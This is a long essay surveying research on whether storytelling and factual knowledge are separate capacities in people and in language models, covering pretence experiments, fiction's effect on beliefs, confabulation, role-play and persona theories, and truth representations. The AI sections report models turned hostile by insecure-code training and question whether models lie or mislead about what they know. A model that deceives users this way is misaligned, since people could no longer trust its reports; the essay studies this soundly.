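The evidence for shared inference is that people reason normally while they pretend. In an experiment by Leslie, two-year-olds filled two toy cups with pretend tea and watched an adult turn one upside down. They pointed to that cup as the empty one, although both had been empty throughout. Nichols and Stich had ten college students act out scenes, including a visit to a fast-food restaurant. A student playing the cashier charged $4.85, took a $20 note in play money and correctly gave $15.15 in change. The students all said no when asked afterwards whether they had ever thought they were really in a restaurant.

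The students also did things that did not follow from any premise. One invented an allergy to pepper. In another scene, a customer asked for a sharper knife, and the waiter brought a two-handed Japanese sword and accidentally beheaded the customer's companion. Nichols and Stich posit a further component, the Script Elaborator, to explain such additions. Their theory is usually used to argue for one mechanism, but it includes a separate component for inventing what happens next, which is a large part of narrative competence. A person with damage to that component could keep all their factual knowledge but tell dull stories.

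The theory faces two objections. The first is that Nichols and Stich admit they have no idea how the UpDater works. Cognitive scientists still don't know how a mind finds the beliefs that a new fact affects without checking all of them, so saying that the same process handles news and stories tells us little about either. The second is that the separate workspace may be unnecessary. A child pretending a banana is a telephone might simply believe that people hold telephones to their ears, and want to behave as she would if the banana were one. Ordinary beliefs and desires would then be enough to explain her pretending, which would take the case for a single capacity further than Nichols and Stich do.

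A finding they cite from Gopnik and Slaughter (1991) suggests that the mind marks pretence in some special way. Three-year-olds could easily recall what they had earlier pretended, but most could not report their earlier mistaken beliefs. If a pretence were just another thought that the child no longer held, the two should have been about equally hard to recall. However, the finding concerns what children can report, and a separate store for pretence is only one of several possible explanations.

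### Reading the same text as news and as literature

The philosopher Derek Matravers goes further and doubts that fiction calls for a special kind of imagining. In his book *Fiction and Narrative* (2014), he argues that the important difference is between confrontations, in which people can act on what is in front of them, and representations, in which they cannot. A person can run away from a wolf they meet but not from one they read about, whether in a novel or a newspaper.

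Matravers starts from research on how people understand texts, in which psychologists use the same terms to describe how readers build a mental model of a true story and an invented one. A biography of Churchill prompts readers to picture the House of Commons just as much as a passage in *Madame Bovary* prompts them to picture Emma. One of his examples is Thomas de Quincey's "The Revolt of the Tartars", a heavily fictionalised account of real events. Matravers claims that the experience of reading it is the same whether people think it is fact, think it is fiction or don't know which it is.

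Mikkonen, in a review of *Fiction and Narrative*, points out that the psychological studies mostly used simple, realistic stories that people read only to understand them, so the results may reveal little about how people read Kafka. Readers may also ask different questions of different texts. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man locked in a room answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding Chinese. Readers seldom ask who locked him in, but they would ask almost at once if he were in a novel. *The Mental Functions of Appreciating Fiction* (2016) also argues that appreciating fiction differs in important ways from appreciating non-fiction, while *Fiction, Imagination, and Narrative* concludes that Matravers's challenge still stands after replies from two of his critics.

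*Effect of Genre Expectations on Text Comprehension* (Zwaan, 1994) tested whether people read and remember a text differently depending on what genre they think it is. Participants read texts presented as either literary stories or news stories, then judged whether various statements matched the texts. In two experiments, those who thought they were reading literature read more slowly. They remembered the surface of the text, such as its wording, better than the other group, but remembered the situation it described less well.

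So Matravers's claim that the experience is the same is too strong, at least where the labels are "literature" and "news". His more basic claim, that the process is the same, could still be true, because readers in both groups remembered wording and situation, and the label only changed the balance between them. Zwaan (1991), in an earlier study with the same kind of design, quotes the view that readers use one set of comprehension operations for stories, news reports and scientific texts, with different purposes and therefore different effects. The 1994 results fit that view well. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that fiction engages an extra faculty for imagining worlds, since readers of "literature" remembered the world described less well.

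The experiment is limited evidence for the present question because the slower reading could have come entirely from expectations about style. A literary label leads people to expect a style worth their attention, as well as events that may be invented. Literary style and invention don't always go together, since a true memoir can be literary, and a pulp thriller is fiction that few people read for its wording.

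### What readers carry out of stories

Green and Brock (2000) used labels that concerned truth more directly, in an experiment described in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* (Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, 2017). People read about a girl who is stabbed to death by a psychiatric patient while shopping with her sister. Some were told that it was a short story, and others that it was a newspaper report. Both groups then rated how far they agreed with various statements, for example that malls are not safe, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust. They also rated how absorbed they had been, including how vividly they had pictured the girl.

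The label had no effect on how absorbed readers were or how far they agreed with the statements, even when Green and Brock counted only those who correctly remembered which label they had seen. But the more absorbed readers were, the more their views matched the story.

Green and Brock tested whether people who already thought malls dangerous found the story more gripping. They collected fifty people's opinions five to nine weeks before the reading, and these opinions did not predict absorption. It is still uncertain whether absorption causes the change in belief. In a later experiment, Green (2004) told some people to relax with a story as if at home and others to think carefully about its arguments, hoping the first group would be more absorbed. The instructions made no difference to absorption, so this experiment's evidence linking absorption to belief is also correlational.

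Marsh, Meade and Roediger tested plain facts, which can be marked right or wrong, unlike vague opinions about malls. In *Learning facts from fiction* (2003), they gave people short stories that stated some facts about the world correctly and others wrongly, followed by a general knowledge test. People gave more right answers after reading the correct facts, but they also repeated the stories' errors as fact. Many readers knew that an answer had been in the story and also mistakenly thought they had known it before the experiment.

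Marsh and Fazio (2006) tried to prevent this with warnings. Their participants read four stories, each with eight references to general knowledge. Half of the references were to facts that 70% of people had known in an earlier survey, and half were to facts that only 15% had known. Half of the references were accurate, and the other half were wrong but plausible. For example, a character correctly calls the instrument that sailors use to navigate by the stars a sextant in one version of a story, and calls it a compass in another. Some people were warned before reading, and others just before the test, that authors take liberties with facts. Readers were told not to guess on the 96-question test. Warned readers made fewer mistakes overall, but they gave the stories' false answers as often as unwarned readers did.

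In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (1997), Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis had students at Princeton and Yale read a story set either at their own university or at the other one. The characters made weakly supported and false claims about the world in passing. The claims influenced the students who read about the other university, but not those who read about their own. Prentice and colleagues concluded that readers tend to accept what they read and have to make some effort to reject it, which they are more likely to do when the setting is familiar. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) repeated the experiment and again found that fiction changed beliefs, but they did not find that the setting mattered, so this explanation is less certain than the effect of fiction on beliefs.

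Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti use such results against the view that all beliefs share a minimum level of regulation for truth. They argue that people form beliefs from fiction with less regard for truth than when they deliberate, even after being told that the text is fiction, and that this difference leaves no shared minimum that could make all of these attitudes beliefs. They are criticizing the theory that belief by its nature aims at truth. Shah and Velleman's later account partly escapes this criticism because it relies on a standard of correctness as well as on regulation. A reader who picks up the wrong name for a sextant from a story is still mistaken by that standard, and would agree if shown a dictionary.

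The readers can also be defended. Novels contain a lot of accurate information about ships, cities and illnesses, and someone who ignored it all would know less. In the laboratory, people who had never heard of a sextant had no better source than the story. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that a story does not meet the conditions for justified belief on someone's word if its readers know it is invented and it comes with a warning. That seems right about the warned readers, but less clearly so about ordinary readers of realistic novels.

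Only some details from stories spread into beliefs. The false details in Marsh and Fazio's stories were plausible and in the background of the plot. None of these experiments suggests that a reader of Anna's story would move the tower on a map. The barrier between fiction and belief thus seems to keep out the obviously invented parts of a story much better than details that might be true. This pattern fits a single memory in which people lose track of where a detail came from, but it also fits two stores with an imperfect barrier, so the reading experiments cannot decide between them. They do count against any view on which people understand stories with a capacity that has no access to their beliefs.

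### Patients who confabulate and patients who cannot narrate

Brain damage might separate storytelling from factual knowledge in a way that ordinary reading cannot. Some patients confabulate, which means they give false accounts of themselves or their surroundings without intending to deceive. (Some researchers use the same word for language models' hallucinations.) Armin Schnider, a Swiss neurologist, described a woman who insisted that she had to leave hospital to feed her baby, although her child was by then over thirty. Her story was coherent, since a mother with a hungry baby would want to go home, but she had lost the ability to tell that the baby belonged to the past.

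Schnider and colleagues tested this explanation in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (1996). Patients looked at a long series of pictures and indicated which ones were repeats. Later they saw the same pictures again and had to indicate only those repeated within the second series. Every picture was familiar by then, so patients could not rely on familiarity. Patients who acted on their confabulations made many more false identifications in the second series than in the first. Other patients with severe memory loss, who did not confabulate in this way, showed no such sharp rise. The confabulating patients could store information, but they confused what was relevant now with what had been relevant earlier. Their injuries typically involved the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes and nearby regions.

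*The Neurology of Narrative* (2001), an essay by literary scholar Kay Young and neurologist Jeffrey Saver, describes the opposite pattern in people who, after damage to other parts of the frontal lobes, no longer organise their experience into a narrative but keep much of their other knowledge. Young and Saver conclude that people who lose the ability to construct narratives have lost their selves, whereas people who lose language, mathematics or memory can still be recognisably themselves.

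The two groups do not establish a double dissociation between storytelling and factual knowledge. Confabulating patients tell fluent stories without checking them against reality, while the other group has knowledge without stories. But a confabulating patient may be entirely wrong about her own week and still know the capital of Peru. Schnider's task measures whether people can tell what belongs to the present, which is only a small part of giving true answers about the world. To show the half of the dissociation that matters here, researchers would need patients who had lost general factual knowledge but could still tell a coherent story.

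The two groups are not even clear opposites in storytelling. Young and Saver list confabulation among the disorders of narrative, describing it as narration without limits. Patients who confabulate can therefore be classed as having either preserved or disordered storytelling. Which description is better depends on whether their accounts stay consistent from one hour to the next. A fluent account can contradict one the patient gave earlier the same day, and the usual tests for confabulation do not score such contradictions.

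Memory loss complicates the comparison further. Most patients who confabulate have severe amnesia, and a storyteller who has forgotten the first scene will have trouble making the third scene fit it. Amnesia can also affect imagination more directly. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach. Most of them described disconnected fragments instead of a coherent place. If remembering and imagining both need the hippocampus, damage to it will tend to impair both, which is some evidence that they share mechanisms.

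Patients who cannot narrate often have executive deficits, which are problems with starting, planning and monitoring what one does. Telling a story takes far more planning than naming a capital, so these patients might fail at stories simply because stories are harder. They might do equally badly at planning a dinner or explaining how to repair a bicycle. A fair comparison would use a factual task of similar length and complexity, such as explaining from memory how a war began. But that explanation is itself close to a narrative, so it is hard to find a factual test that is as difficult as telling a story but does not resemble one.

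The evidence from both groups is hard to interpret because a burst blood vessel or a blow to the head rarely damages only one small region. Two functions can fail together because they depend on neighbouring parts of the brain, and storytelling can suffer when a patient loses any one of several unrelated functions that contribute to it. Young and Saver's essay cannot rule out these explanations because it draws together earlier clinical reports and does not test matched groups of patients on the same tasks.

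Semantic dementia destroys knowledge of the world but spares speech, so it seems a better place to look for the missing case, a person who has lost factual knowledge but can still tell stories. But if stories depend on that knowledge, a person who no longer knows what a pumpkin looks like should also get the pumpkin wrong in a fairy tale. A patient who told good stories despite such losses would be strong evidence for a separate narrative capacity, provided that the stories required the lost knowledge.

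## Whether a language model tracks truth or only what the text calls for

People use facts to follow stories. In a language model the dependence might run the other way, with stating facts as one more kind of storytelling. A common sceptical argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text.
2. The likely continuation depends on what kind of text it is, not on what is true.
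3. A model therefore tracks what the text calls for.
4. A factual text calls for true statements, so a model's true answers are just the special case in which the text is a factual one.

On this view, a model uses a single capacity to write "Rome" in Anna's story and "Paris" in a guidebook. That capacity is close to narrative competence, and factual writing is one of the genres it covers.

The second premise is doubtful because the likely continuation can depend on both the kind of text and the facts, as it does in a guidebook. Defenders of the argument can accept this, since they mean that the model uses the facts only to produce a fitting continuation, and that nothing in the model amounts to a commitment to what is true.

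### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known version of the argument. A chatbot's text typically starts with a hidden preamble that describes a helpful assistant, followed by sample dialogue. The model then writes what such a character would plausibly say next. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" because that is the best way to stay in character. It can do so because its training text often names Paris as the capital in places where accuracy matters.

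An actor usually studies one part in advance, but a model doesn't settle on one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model can simply give answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object, and then asks it to generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. (Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer and could record an object there, a possibility that Shanahan and colleagues mention.)

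The idea behind this example comes from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which describes the model as a simulator and the characters it produces as simulacra. At any point, many characters fit the text so far, and each new word rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that none of its characters is its true voice. On this view, a user who coaxes a chatbot into threatening him has not discovered what it really thinks.

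Role play also offers a way to sort false statements. A model whose training ended before December 2022 may claim that France are the football world champions, which they were from 2018 until that month. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken, and the model is playing an honest character whose knowledge is out of date. It can also play a dishonest character, such as a car dealer who deceives one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, or it can make things up.

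Generating an answer many times should help distinguish invention, error and lying. Invented answers vary, while a mistake stored in the weights recurs. A lie may also recur, but a good liar adapts it to what each listener already knows, so asking in different contexts can expose it.

Sorting errors this way means conceding part of the sceptical argument, because a mistake can be stored in the weights only if the weights can also store correct information. Role play is then a theory of how a model uses stored information, and it leaves open whether the model also represents which statements are true.

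In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is produced without concern for whether it is true. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, whereas a chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which does not, and argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

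The fact that one process produces both a model's truths and its errors is weak evidence that the model is indifferent to truth, since human memory also produces both in this way. But a model could register what is true and still be fairly called a bullshitter, just as a salesman who talks nonsense about a car may know exactly what is wrong with it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea of role play to trained assistants. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude assistants, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training a model to give a certain reply makes it more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

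This explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also produced text expressing a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because a writer who supplies it on request need not be malicious. In another case, a model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for much of the 1880s, although the training text never mentioned the number of states. The model apparently gave the answer of a nineteenth-century character, as the sceptical argument would predict.

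Even so, a character's mistakes sometimes come from the author's own limits. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues point out that the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have the same false belief. They suspect that many of an assistant's odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", are of the second kind, because the model is trying to play a competent assistant but lacks the ability. So a theory of the Assistant's character cannot by itself predict which of its answers are true.

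### Why a predictor might need the truth

The sceptical argument infers what a trained model tracks from what training rewards. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reject that inference because in many settings a system has to track the truth to achieve something else. Natural selection, for example, rewards monkeys for leaving offspring, not for having accurate beliefs, but a monkey that knows where the leopard is will tend to leave more offspring. Similarly, tracking the truth might help a model predict the next word.

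Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that models cannot represent the world because developers train them only to predict words. They argue against a rival explanation, that memorisation and shallow shortcuts account for everything a model does. That explanation would support scepticism more strongly, because a model could complete "The capital of Peru is" with a memorised word without representing anything about Peru.

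These replies show that a predictor could track truth, but they don't show how doing so would improve its predictions. A model that can supply "Paris" in a guidebook may not also need an internal mark that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Such a mark would be useful if the truth of one sentence helped to predict the next.

### A toy model of a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tracking truth helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the hoax claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability after "the earth is".

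To check this on real text, they used 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled each mention as certainly true or certainly false, and about 2.1% were labelled false. Two mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be by chance. But in labelling schemes of this kind, a false event is one that the text presents as not having happened, such as a strike that a union called off. An accurate article may contain several of these, so the figures show that denials cluster in articles but don't establish that falsehoods do.

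The rest of the study examines what a model learns in a very simple artificial setting where the hypothesis is true by design. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. For each example, the program that generates the training text makes both attributes correct with probability ρ. Otherwise, it draws both at random from a list of A attributes. No word or change of style marks the random examples.

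Suppose that a model has memorised all the correct pairs and has to predict the last attribute. If it ignores the earlier pair, its best policy is to give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. If it can tell from the earlier pair how the coin landed, it can be certain of the correct attribute in true examples and treat all attributes as equally likely in random ones. When A is very large, this reduces its average prediction error by

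H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The gain is largest, at one bit per example, when half of the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is about 0.08 bits, but training still favours a model that makes the distinction.

The simplest model they study has one layer and gives equal weight to every word it has read so far. It learns to detect a false pair through simple addition and subtraction:

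1. Each subject learns to add a vote for its correct attribute, so "capital of France" adds a vote for "Paris".
2. Each subject also learns to subtract a copy of itself. Each attribute learns to add a copy of the subject it belongs to, and to subtract a vote for itself.
3. After "capital of France, Paris", these contributions largely cancel. "Paris" puts back the copy of "capital of France" and removes the vote for "Paris". After "capital of France, Rome", they do not cancel, because "Rome" adds a copy of "capital of Italy" and subtracts a vote for "Rome".
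4. The model then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales its internal activity to a fixed size. After a true pair there is less activity, so the step magnifies what remains, including the vote for the next correct attribute. After a false pair it magnifies that vote less, and the model's prediction is less confident.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the sizes of the two copies and b₁ and b₂ the sizes of the two votes. The squared length of their sum is a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂² after a false pair and (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)² after a true one. Because all four sizes are positive, the cancellation always makes the squared length smaller after a true pair, by 2a₁a₂ + 2b₁b₂.

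After normalisation, a flat boundary separates the model's internal activity for true pairs from that for false ones. The model therefore has a truth direction, a line along which true and false statements separate. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, this model has no such boundary at the point where it reads the attribute.

They also trained a one-layer model with fewer simplifications, using 512 subjects and making 99% of the examples true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training. It then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in random examples, where that certainty was misplaced. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and predictions in random examples became less certain at around the same time. With 99.9% true examples, the direction took longer to appear. With only true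 examples, it never appeared in this version of the model, which had no falsehoods to distinguish from truths. The model could therefore store facts without representing whether a text agreed with them.

Small models trained on English sentences about one type of fact at a time went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity towards its average for true statements tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. The researchers regard the toy model as one way a truth signal can arise, and do not claim that Llama uses the same mechanism.

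This weakens the second step of the sceptical argument, because representing what is true can help even a model trained only to predict text. But much of the argument still holds. In the toy model, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject, so a myth that most web pages repeat would count as true. The model also uses its truth signal to detect when true statements are no longer likely, which does not amount to a preference for truth.

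The toy model's false texts are also very unlike fiction, because they are random, while Anna's story moves one landmark and leaves the Tiber where it is. A signal that only marks the story as false would not be enough for a model to predict the right river. The model would also have to separate the facts the story changes from the ones it keeps.

### What training on correct answers adds

The sceptical argument's first premise describes pretraining, but developers then train assistants further, reinforcing accurate answers and discouraging inaccurate ones, as Marks and colleagues describe. If most web pages repeat a myth, pretraining favours the myth, but a grader who knows better can reward the correct answer. Developers can do this directly only for answers they can check. For other answers, they depend on the model to generalise from the accurate answers it has learned.

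The sceptic can reply that this training only changes the text the model is continuing, which is now a dialogue with an accurate assistant and so calls for accurate answers. Some evidence supports this reply. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the technical details of a programming file instead of a poem, as though the request had been a line in that file. An assistant's habits, including accuracy, might likewise be missing when the model writes other kinds of text.

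Other evidence suggests that the change affects more than the assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, even though the user, not the assistant, was reporting the result. The pattern held across 50 variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pretrained base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

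The coin experiment shows that the assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes for someone else, but not whether its knowledge can do the same. A similar experiment could test whether training the model on correct answers also makes its imitation of a careless forum post more accurate. If it did, the model would be worse at predicting such posts, and factual training would have begun to interfere with one kind of storytelling ability.

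### What the sceptic denies

People who say that a model "only plays a part" may be making any of three claims:

- The model has no internal state that tracks truth.
- The model has such a state but does not assert from it.
- The state that tracks truth belongs to a persona, and not to the model.

The toy model makes it hard to argue from training methods alone that language models have no such state. To find out, researchers have to look inside particular models and know what would count as finding such a state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across topics, and the model should use it when producing text. A signal that separates true from false statements about cities but fails on their negations would not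 qualify.

The claim that a model has an internal state that tracks truth but doesn't base its statements on it comes closest to the charge of bullshit. Early studies found that probes of a model's internal activity often judged statements more accurately than the model's own outputs did, and some researchers concluded that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, questioned whether lying had to be the explanation. Some probes may be more accurate because researchers train them on statements labelled true or false, which is help the model itself does not get. Good storytelling also requires a gap between internal state and output. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that when models were prompted to play historical figures, their statements changed but the internal signs of truth changed little.

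An example from Marks and colleagues shows how the claim about personas differs from this. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob honestly reports that he doesn't know. No character lies, but the system gives a false impression of what it has stored. Whether the system has been dishonest depends on whether its answer is judged against what Bob knows or what the model has stored.

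The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) addresses that choice in work that he summarises in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the announcement of a seminar. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that Chalmers considers:

- the model itself
- the hardware that runs it
- a virtual instance of the model, which may be spread over several machines
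- the thread that connects the successive steps of one conversation.

Chalmers prefers a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. According to Lehigh University's announcement *Selfridge Lecture*, he compares the situation to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one set of memories at work and another at home.

He calls such an entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if it behaves in a way that makes sense for something with that belief, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a real one. The answer matters a great deal for whether a model has experiences, but less for whether it has factual knowledge. If a conversation reliably yields true answers about Peru, someone can use them to plan a trip there without settling that question.

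According to Chalmers, a persona's beliefs need not be a pretence. Sturgeon and colleagues credit him with distinguishing a model that only plays a role from one that has realised it. A model that writes as Aristotle for a page may only be playing him, while one that acts on the same views in every test might have realised the role.

Others deny that there is anyone to hold the beliefs. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes the illusionist position, defended by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. One of Birch's reasons is that several models may process a single conversation. This is a good reason not to identify the character with any one model, but a weaker one against Chalmers's proposal, because a thread of memory can pass from one machine to another.

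### Reports about experience

A model's answer to "Do you have experiences?" is also a continuation of a text, and each of the three claims has a different implication for how far the answer can be trusted.

If a language model has no state that tracks truth, its answer to a question about its feelings reflects only what the conversation calls for. A claim to feel joy and a denial of any feeling would then be equally weak evidence of what the model feels. The model might still have feelings, just as an animal that cannot report its pain may still be in pain.

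If a language model has such a state but doesn't base its assertions on it, the toy model gives researchers little reason to hope that they can ignore the language model's text and read the answer from its internal activity. The toy model's truth signal registers agreement with what the training text repeats, and texts often repeat the capital of France. They also contain many opinions about whether machines can feel, but a model's pretraining text cannot include observations of that model's own experience, because the model did not yet exist. Levinstein and Herrmann likewise doubt that a model asked about its beliefs would consult its internal state. It only needs to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favours.

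Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers using the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They then had Gemma 3 process an existing conversation in which a different model had discussed its own consciousness, and tested the classifier again. It still classified answers about basic science mostly correctly, but its classifications reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), where it labeled "yes" false before the conversation and true after it.

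The change was much weaker when the model had read a science fiction story clearly presented as a story. A conversation the model takes part in therefore seems to affect this signal more than a story about someone else does. Researchers cannot determine whether the model has experiences from an internal signal that depends so much on the preceding conversation.

If the truth-tracking state belongs to a persona, a report can be true of the character and false of the computer system. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, apparently describing a human shopkeeper. A report of frustration could likewise be true only of the character. On Chalmers's view, such a report would be about the entity tied to that conversation. A report of distress in one conversation would then not contradict a denial in another, because the two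 would be about different entities.

Developers can also directly train how an assistant answers questions about its emotions. Marks and colleagues discuss several options, including training it to deny having emotions or to reply that the matter is unclear and that it was trained to say so. They warn that trained denials could backfire. A model that has learned to give the Assistant many human traits might infer that the Assistant believes it has moral status and is lying about it, perhaps under pressure, and might then portray it as resentful. They also cite studies that found a small number of internal features in trained assistants that the pretrained models lacked, some of them connected with questions about the model's emotions. Further training thus seems to shape these answers, so an assistant's reports about its feelings are partly evidence of how its developers trained it.

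## What models learn from fiction and from factual text

Developers put novels, encyclopedias and web pages into the same training data, so researchers usually can't tell which kind of text gave a model which ability. One way to find out is to train two otherwise identical models, one with fiction and one without. If models learn the two abilities separately, fiction should improve storytelling and leave factual knowledge roughly as it was.

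### Adding novels to an encyclopedia

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, came close to running this experiment. They used BERT, a Google design a few years older than ChatGPT. BERT learns by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. Google trained the original on Wikipedia and about seven thousand novels.

Roland and So trained two new versions from scratch on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a website for self-published books. The researchers then hid words in articles and novels that neither model had seen. On Wikipedia, the Wikipedia-only model correctly predicted 65% of the hidden words and the mixed model 63%. On novels, the figures were 54% and 66%.

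These figures count only each model's top guess. Roland and So also measured how much probability the models gave to the right word. On novels, the mixed model was ahead by about 1.03 bits per word, giving the right word roughly twice the probability. On Wikipedia, it gave the right word about 15% less probability. Replacing a quarter of the encyclopedia with novels therefore improved predictions a great deal on fiction and worsened them slightly on Wikipedia. But a model trained on no novels could still guess more than half the words in one, presumably because English grammar and common phrases are much the same in novels and encyclopedias.

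The mixed model did better than the encyclopedia model on a couple of dozen words, even in Wikipedia articles. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "him", and others were "know", "want", "could" and "something". Compared with the encyclopedia model, it did worst on a group of words that included the names Michelle and Ronnie.

Roland and So explain that a name appears to refer to someone outside the text, while a pronoun refers to someone already mentioned in it. A model has to track whom the passage is about to fill in a hidden "her", but it often needs outside facts, such as who sang the song or won the match, to fill in a hidden "Michelle". On this reading, novels improved a skill needed for stories and weakened one needed for factual answers.

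The evidence for the second half of that reading is weak. The mixed model was also trained on 500 million fewer words of Wikipedia, so its training data may have left out the articles that mention Michelle and Ronnie. Alternatively, training on novels may have led it to give some probability to almost any name, since a novelist can call a character anything. A third model, trained only on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, would help decide between these explanations.

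The pronoun result is stronger, because seeing fewer articles should not make a model better at reading them. Something in the novels helped, but it may not have been that they were fiction, since letters and memoirs also contain many pronouns. The improved words also include the euro and pound signs, which have no obvious connection with storytelling.

Guessing hidden words also differs from knowing facts. When Roland and So had the models generate sentences, the encyclopedia model produced one, with dates, about elections to the Lok Sabha in British India in 1902. The Lok Sabha is the lower house of independent India's parliament, and its first election was in 1951–52. The model had learned what an encyclopedia entry sounds like, but it made up the content. Roland and So did not test factual knowledge, though they could have asked both models to fill in the capital of Peru.

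Roland and So's evidence about storytelling is more direct, though it covers only short stretches of text. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what a character thought or did. They also searched unseen novels for the passages on which training with fiction had helped most, and took the top one from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character, and most came from a turning point in the plot. In one, a man clenches his jaw and the woman watching him concludes that he wants to argue.

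Narrative competence includes inferring a character's motive from a clenched jaw and remembering forty pages later that two characters have quarrelled. A test on 100-word passages can't measure the second. The comparison between novels and Wikipedia is also limited because Wikipedia contains many stories too, in its biographies, accounts of battles and plot summaries. It therefore supports only the modest conclusion that novels teach a model some things about the people in a text better than an encyclopedia of the same size does.

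### Models trained only on stories

A model trained only on stories is the reverse case. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Some of the models they trained on these stories had fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with about 1.5 billion in GPT-2 XL, but still wrote several paragraphs that were fluent and mostly consistent.

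This was a surprise in 2023, when models of that size trained on ordinary text could barely write a coherent sentence. Researchers have since used such models mainly as networks small enough to analyze in detail. The result shows that a model needs very little encyclopedic knowledge to write a simple story. For example, it can write about a girl who loses her ball and finds it again without having seen the word "Peru" in training.

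The stories are full of facts that small children know, such as that balls roll and that a child who falls over may cry, so the experiment does not show that a model can tell stories without knowledge of the world. Restricting the vocabulary also restricted the facts the model needed, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The same model would be no use for Anna's walk, because it would have no information about the tower or the Tiber.

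Eldan and Li also compared networks of different shapes. Their results suggested that wider networks, which have more room to represent each word, were better at completing simple facts, while deeper ones, which process the text in more steps, were better at keeping track of a story's context. If this holds for larger models, the two abilities depend on width and depth in different proportions. That would be a difference of degree, since every model they compared used the same weights for both.

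### Taking facts out of the network

Researchers can also try to keep facts out of a model's weights, instead of choosing what it reads. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn during pretraining to look facts up. The developers annotated their whole training corpus and extracted 54.6 million facts, which they stored in a database outside the network. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and a value, such as the Eiffel Tower, its location and Paris. When a text requires one of these values, the model writes a query and receives the answer from the database.

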